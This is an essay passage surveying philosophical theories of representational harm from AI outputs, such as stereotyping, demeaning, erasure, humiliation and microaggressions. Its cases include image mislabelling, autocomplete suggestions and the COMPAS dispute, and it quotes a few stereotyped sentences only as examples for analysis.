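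The AI Overview about being alone with an Algerian shows why the distinction is useful. The locution was a text that included a police number, and the illocution was a warning. Its effects might have included a frightened user, a new belief that Algerians are dangerous, or an Algerian reader's anger. A screenshot is enough to establish that the system produced a warning, but we would have to study its readers to learn its effects.

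Corvi and colleagues then define three kinds of act. Their examples come from a set of machine-written sentences that developers use to train software to detect toxic language.

| Act | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Presents a group's members as alike and different from others, and treats a trait as a sign of genuine membership | "Gay men are not very masculine" |
| Demeaning | Disempowers a group by presenting it as different, without treating any trait as a sign of genuine membership | "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" |
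| Erasing | Disempowers a group by ignoring or denying differences that matter socially | "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing" |

The stereotyping example implies that a masculine gay man is less genuinely gay. On this definition, stereotypes can be flattering and can be about individuals as well as groups.

The Algerian warning counts as demeaning because the full list of acts includes advice to avoid a group. A researcher who searched only for statements such as "Algerians are dangerous" would miss it. But Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not dealt with patterns across outputs. Their definitions apply to one output at a time, so they would not capture the contrast between this warning and the gentler answer about an Italian, or a shortage of women among a hundred generated lawyers.

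The categories can also be hard to apply. A footnote in the paper classes inspiration porn as stereotyping, while the full list puts calling a group "so brave" under demeaning. A sentence could fit both, but two people coding the same story about a heroic wheelchair user might well choose different categories.

A bigger difficulty is how these acts cause harm. Corvi and colleagues argue that an output does representational harm when it entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, such as one that ranks straight people above gay people. To entrench the hierarchy, the output must present the ranking as right, justify it, encourage people to act on it, or redefine the groups within it. A sentence that only mentions discrimination against gay people does none of these. They call entrenchment a real-world impact that occurs as soon as the system produces the output. But a researcher can identify it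 only by interpreting the words, and no measurement of readers could show that it had not happened.

Their explanation of meaning makes this harder to accept. They argue that because software has no intentions, its output gets its meaning from the people who interpret it. In that case, a text that nobody reads should not entrench anything. It would be safer to treat entrenchment as a testable prediction about what happens when many people read such texts.

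In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) reviewed earlier definitions of representational harm and found that nearly all relied on observable human behaviour, such as discrimination or violence against a group. They argue that such behaviour is only a sign of the harm, which consists of damaging changes in how people think and feel. For example, software may rate an applicant as a credit risk but still approve the loan. The applicant loses no money but may come to think less of themselves.

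Chien and Danks's case study is a conversation in which a user asked ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and received a list that included Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo and Neymar, but no women. They ask whether such an answer might make a girl less likely to pursue the sport, put more pressure on her to prove herself, or lead any reader to see soccer as a men's game. They did not test for these effects, but suggest measuring them with established psychological questionnaires, including a four-question scale of how competent people feel. People would have to answer before and after using the chatbot, and some effects might take years to appear, which would make them very hard to trace to one conversation.

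Corvi and colleagues regard Chien and Danks's work as complementary to theirs, since it classifies effects and theirs classifies outputs. But the two teams disagree about what representational harm is. If an experiment found that a stereotyped picture changed nobody's beliefs, feelings or behaviour, Chien and Danks would find no harm. Corvi and colleagues, if they extended their theory to images, would still say that the picture had entrenched a hierarchy.

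Focusing on psychological effects has the advantage that evidence can disprove a claim of harm, but the drawback that people can get used to insults. If someone has met so many demeaning labels that another makes no difference, questionnaires given before and after the latest one would show no harm. Moral philosophers have tried to explain why such labelling would still be wrong.

### Demeaning, disrespect and humiliation

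Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, argues that most research on fair algorithms rests on the idea of distributing benefits equally. That idea explains why denying loans to one group is wrong, but not why stereotyping is. A system that insulted every group equally often would satisfy equal distribution and still be objectionable. Kong therefore adds relational equality, the ideal of a society in which people relate as equals and no group ranks above another.

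In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Deborah Hellman argues that treating people differently violates their equality, and is wrong, when it demeans them. Whether it demeans them depends on its social context. Reinhardt, in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, applies this to software and retells Hellman's main example. In his autobiography, Nelson Mandela recalls that South African prisons under apartheid made Black prisoners wear shorts, while white and Asian prisoners wore long trousers. Shorts were practical in that climate, but the British upper class had traditionally dressed small boys in them, so the rule treated Black men as children.

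On Hellman's view, the rule was wrong even if the shorts were more comfortable, the official who ordered them meant no insult, and a particular prisoner didn't mind. Reinhardt considers this view especially useful for algorithms, because people often don't know that software has sorted them and so can't feel demeaned by it.

Apple's software returned a photograph of William Damien's grandmother in a search for dogs. She had died, so she could not feel insulted, and there is no sign that Apple intended the result. Hellman's view still explains the objection, because the result likened a Black woman to an animal in a society with a long history of that comparison. It is much harder to argue that the "Animal" label on a white family's children demeaned them, since it had no such history behind it.

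Reinhardt disagrees with Hellman on two points. Hellman thinks that demeaning involves a comparison, while Reinhardt argues that the shorts would have demeaned Black prisoners even if white prisoners had worn them too. If Hellman is right, testers need to compare how a system treats different groups to show that it demeans people, whereas a single output can be enough if Reinhardt is right. Hellman also thinks that people can demean only those over whom they have power, which Reinhardt denies. This second disagreement makes little difference for Google or Apple, but it could matter for a classifier that a hobbyist puts online.

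Hellman says little about why demeaning people is wrong, so Reinhardt turns to Immanuel Kant. Kant held that everyone owes others respect, in the sense of not acting in ways that deny their dignity. This doesn't require admiration or any other feeling. Reinhardt leaves open who has this duty when software does the sorting. Diberardino and colleagues suggest an answer with the example of an earthquake. It can harm people but can't wrong them, though those responsible for inadequate building codes can. By the same reasoning, the duty falls on the people who build and use the software.

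Hellman's view is close to Avishai Margalit's account of humiliation, which she discusses. *The Decent Society* (1996) defines humiliation without requiring intention, so conditions can humiliate people even without a humiliator, but only if human beings created those conditions. The airport scanners are an example. The manufacturer wanted to find weapons and the officer wanted to keep the queue moving, but together they created a system in which a transgender traveller's body set off an alarm. The traveller had a sound reason to feel humiliated, whatever anyone intended. People had designed the system and could change it, as the Transportation Security Administration eventually did.

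The two views usually lead to the same verdict, but Margalit's covers some cases that Hellman's does not, because Hellman's test applies only when someone distinguishes between people. For example, a Dutch parent whom officials accused of fraud over a missing signature had good reason to feel humiliated even if they treated every nationality alike.

In *Disrespect, Harm, and Wrongful Stereotyping*, Beeghly argues that stereotyping is wrongful when it is either disrespectful or harmful. She draws on *This Bridge Called My Back* (1981), an anthology by queer, working-class women of colour, in which contributors describe both the disrespect of being stereotyped and the harm it causes.

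Two cases from language models show why it is useful that Beeghly's theory lets either disrespect or harm make stereotyping wrongful. Gemini's profile of Sunita Kamble, the invented Dalit entrepreneur, praised her and nobody lost a job because of it, but it was arguably disrespectful to build her whole career around her caste. A theory based only on harm might miss this. A hiring tool that marks down African American English may never show its scores to applicants, who would then see no insult but could still lose work. A theory based only on expressed disrespect might miss that case. Because her theory covers both, Beeghly has to specify which harms make stereotyping wrongful, and she uses theories of discrimination to do so.

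### Small slights from software

Most of these theories apply best to a single serious output. In *Algorithmic Microaggressions*, McClure and Wald (2022) look at outputs that seem too minor to complain about. In their view, such slights are microaggressions because they help keep marginalised groups oppressed. Some microaggressions come from surroundings, such as a wall of portraits that shows only white faces, and McClure and Wald argue that software can create such surroundings online. A stereotyping microaggression occurs when software presents a negative stereotype, and an erasure microaggression occurs when software works badly for a group or leaves it out.

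McClure and Wald use Google's autocomplete as their case. The cover of Safiya Noble's book showed a search beginning "why are Black women so", with suggested endings that included "angry", "loud" and "lazy". Google later removed many suggestions of this kind. When McClure and Wald searched in July 2021, "Why are Black women" and "Why are lesbians" produced no suggestions, and "Why are Jews" produced three instead of the usual ten. They argue that Google had replaced a stereotyping microaggression with an erasure microaggression, because a useful feature had stopped working for searches about these groups.

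McClure and Wald also think that missing suggestions deprive people of knowledge. Autocomplete could lead a Black woman to information about unequal pay or the risks of childbirth, but without those suggestions she has to know what to search for. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it hermeneutical injustice when marginalised people lack the concepts to make sense of their own experience, as women did before the term "sexual harassment" existed. McClure and Wald think that each missing suggestion adds very slightly to this injustice.

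McClure and Wald's argument about missing suggestions is weaker than their criticism of the stereotypes. Google has said that autocomplete saves users more than 200 years of typing a day, or about 6.3 billion seconds. People make billions of searches a day, so it probably saves about a second per search. Small losses can add up, but McClure and Wald have no evidence that anyone learned less because the suggestions were missing. "Why are white men" also produced no suggestions, but they reply that white men, as such, are not an oppressed group, so the gap does not add to any existing exclusion.

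McClure and Wald want Google to suggest searches that counter stereotypes. They compare this to the work of Chester Pierce, the psychiatrist who developed the idea of microaggressions and advised the children's programme *Sesame Street*, which showed Black adults in positions of authority. Google would then have to decide openly what to recommend. McClure and Wald think it already makes such judgements, since any ranking depends on a view of what is relevant. Even spelling correction involves a trade-off between convenience for most people and errors for those who use unfamiliar words.

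### "A machine has no intentions, so it cannot insult anyone"

People usually excuse an insult more readily when they learn it was unintended. Software has no intentions, so it may seem odd to take offence at the label it gives a photo.

Reinhardt points out that if demeaning someone required intention, no algorithm could do it. This follows from the objection but doesn't refute it. A better reply is that people can also demean others unintentionally, for example by assuming that a female doctor is a nurse, often because of a prejudice they don't know they have. Reinhardt adds that machine learning can combine harmless-looking data into a demeaning pattern that no developer planned.

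Corvi and colleagues explain how words can insult even when no speaker means them. Readers understand a generated sentence through the same conventions as any other. Those conventions make "gorilla" under a photograph of a Black man an insult, even though the classifier only returned the label with the highest score.

The objection is still right that a classifier can't be guilty of anything. Some philosophers worry that nobody else is guilty either, because neither users nor designers fully control a system that learns. McClure and Wald answer with an argument by Sebastian Köhler, who compares such systems to animals that people train and use. The owner of a guard dog can't predict every bite but chose to train the dog and put it at the gate. McClure and Wald conclude that companies bear most of the responsibility, because they build and train the systems, while users often have little choice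 about using them.

How much blame a company deserves also depends on what it could have foreseen. Google might have claimed in June 2015 that it could not have foreseen its error, but Facebook could hardly claim the same in 2021, when its software offered viewers more "videos about Primates", because the Google case had been famous for six years.

### "Some generalisations are true"

Chien and Danks acknowledge that a model associating less education with lower creditworthiness may describe the economy correctly, and that governments could use that information to design better policies. They add that removing the association might hurt people by leading banks to approve loans without the support borrowers need.

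Truth is a better defence of a statistic about a group than of a guess about one person. McClure and Wald mention the philosopher Rima Basu's example of a golf club where the only Black man is probably an employee. Basu argues that a visitor should not assume he is, even if the evidence supports it, because a mistake would wrong him. Suppose that nine in ten Black men at such clubs are staff, and that photo software tags them all as "waiter". It would mislabel at least 100 of every 1,000 men. The tag "man" would always be right and would lose very little information.

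A lender, by contrast, has to estimate the risk of each loan, and ignoring accurate information makes the estimate worse. The defence is therefore strongest when a decision depends on the estimate and weakest when software labels people with a trait that nobody asked about. Even a lender would have to show that the trait predicts repayment better than the applicant's own record does.

A label can also cause some of its own accuracy. Suppose that 40 of 100 students whom software rates "at risk" would have failed anyway, and that the label discourages ten others so much that they fail too. The software will seem right about 50 of the 100. Before a university cites that figure to defend the label, it needs to know how many students would have failed without the label.

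### "Offence is subjective"

The interviews with dialect speakers and disabled people showed that people react differently to the same output. If hurt feelings were enough to make an output wrong, a company would have to remove anything that upset anybody.

Most of these theories avoid that result because they don't rely on feelings. Hellman looks at what a distinction means in its social context, and Margalit requires a sound reason. Diberardino and colleagues hold that an offence becomes harmful only if it is reasonable to take offence, which depends partly on how long the cause lasts and whether people can avoid it or chose to encounter it. On this view, a bad smell on the street does no harm to someone who can walk away, but a transgender traveller can't avoid a body scanner without missing the flight.

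McClure and Wald think Google went wrong by responding to offence. A company that acts only on complaints will protect the groups that complain most effectively. Google removed suggestions that had attracted bad publicity, including those about white men, but a 2020 study by Roy and Ayalon still found many disparaging suggestions about older women.

These replies replace disagreement about feelings with disagreement about meaning. Someone who knew nothing of British schoolboys might see no insult in Mandela's shorts, and Steven Lukes made a similar criticism of Margalit's "sound reason". But people can support a claim about meaning with evidence, such as how others have used a word or image, who used it against whom, and how members of the group understand it. The evidence that "gorilla" is insulting is overwhelming. The evidence is more mixed for an AI edit that removes a skin condition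 from a workplace photograph, since some people would have asked for the change.

The objection is stronger against Chien and Danks, because they define harm by changes in people's minds. In one experiment, some men were more upset when software wrongly detected lipstick on a man than when it made a stereotyped error. A questionnaire could accurately record that distress without showing whether the software had treated anyone badly.

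### "Categorising people is unavoidable, and sometimes necessary"

Reinhardt accepts the first half of this objection. An algorithm has to make distinctions to do anything, and many distinctions between people are harmless or even obligatory. Germany requires its president to be at least 40. An adult can take aspirin for a headache, but a one-year-old shouldn't, because it can cause a fatal illness. Sorting by age isn't wrong in either case, so critics need a test such as Hellman's to identify which distinctions are wrong.

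Researchers also need social categories to find discrimination. Kong describes the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals about twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Neither side could have made its case without knowing the defendants' race. Deleting race from the data would have hidden the gap without closing it, because other variables can carry the same information.

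This is a strong argument for keeping some categories, but it doesn't justify every use of them. A court does not rank anyone by recording race to check its software for errors. If the software used the same field to raise a defendant's score, that use would probably fail Hellman's test. Under stigma theory, too, a label that only auditors see need not lead to separation or lost status.

The defence is weaker when the categories are wrong, as in audits that sort every face into "male" or "female". People can describe themselves in a survey or a benefits system, but auditors can't ask everyone who appears in millions of photographs from the web, so they have to decide whether the chance of finding discrimination justifies labelling strangers.

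### Which theories depend on measured effects

Researchers who accept different theories need different evidence to show that an output harmed or wronged someone.

| Theory | What someone has to show | Evidence of felt or measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic stigma | All four elements, backed by power | Needed for lost status or discrimination |
| Speech acts | The output stereotypes, demeans or erases | Not needed for entrenchment, but needed for claims about beliefs or feelings |
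| Changes in minds | Damaging changes in thoughts or feelings | Always needed |
| Demeaning (Hellman) | The distinction demeans people in its social context | Not needed |
| Humiliation (Margalit) | People have a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured | Not needed |
| Disrespect or harm | Either one | Needed only for harm |
| Microaggressions | The output helps to maintain oppression | Not needed for a single slight to count, but needed for claims about accumulated damage |

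Some theories hold that categorisation can wrong people even without felt or measured effects, but applying these theories still requires facts. Someone who calls a label demeaning has to know its history and how people understand it. Interviews can provide some of this information, which can't be learned from testing the software alone.

The theories differ most over outputs that the people they describe never see. The Black men in the Facebook video may not have known about the prompt that labelled them primates. On Hellman's view, the prompt still demeaned them and other Black people. Chien and Danks would need to know how it affected the people who saw it, and stigma theory would require evidence that someone then lost status or faced discrimination.

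The type of evidence needed should also depend on what the people affected are asking for. Facebook owed an apology as soon as it knew the prompt's wording. A student who seeks compensation for a delayed degree has to show that a risk score caused the delay.
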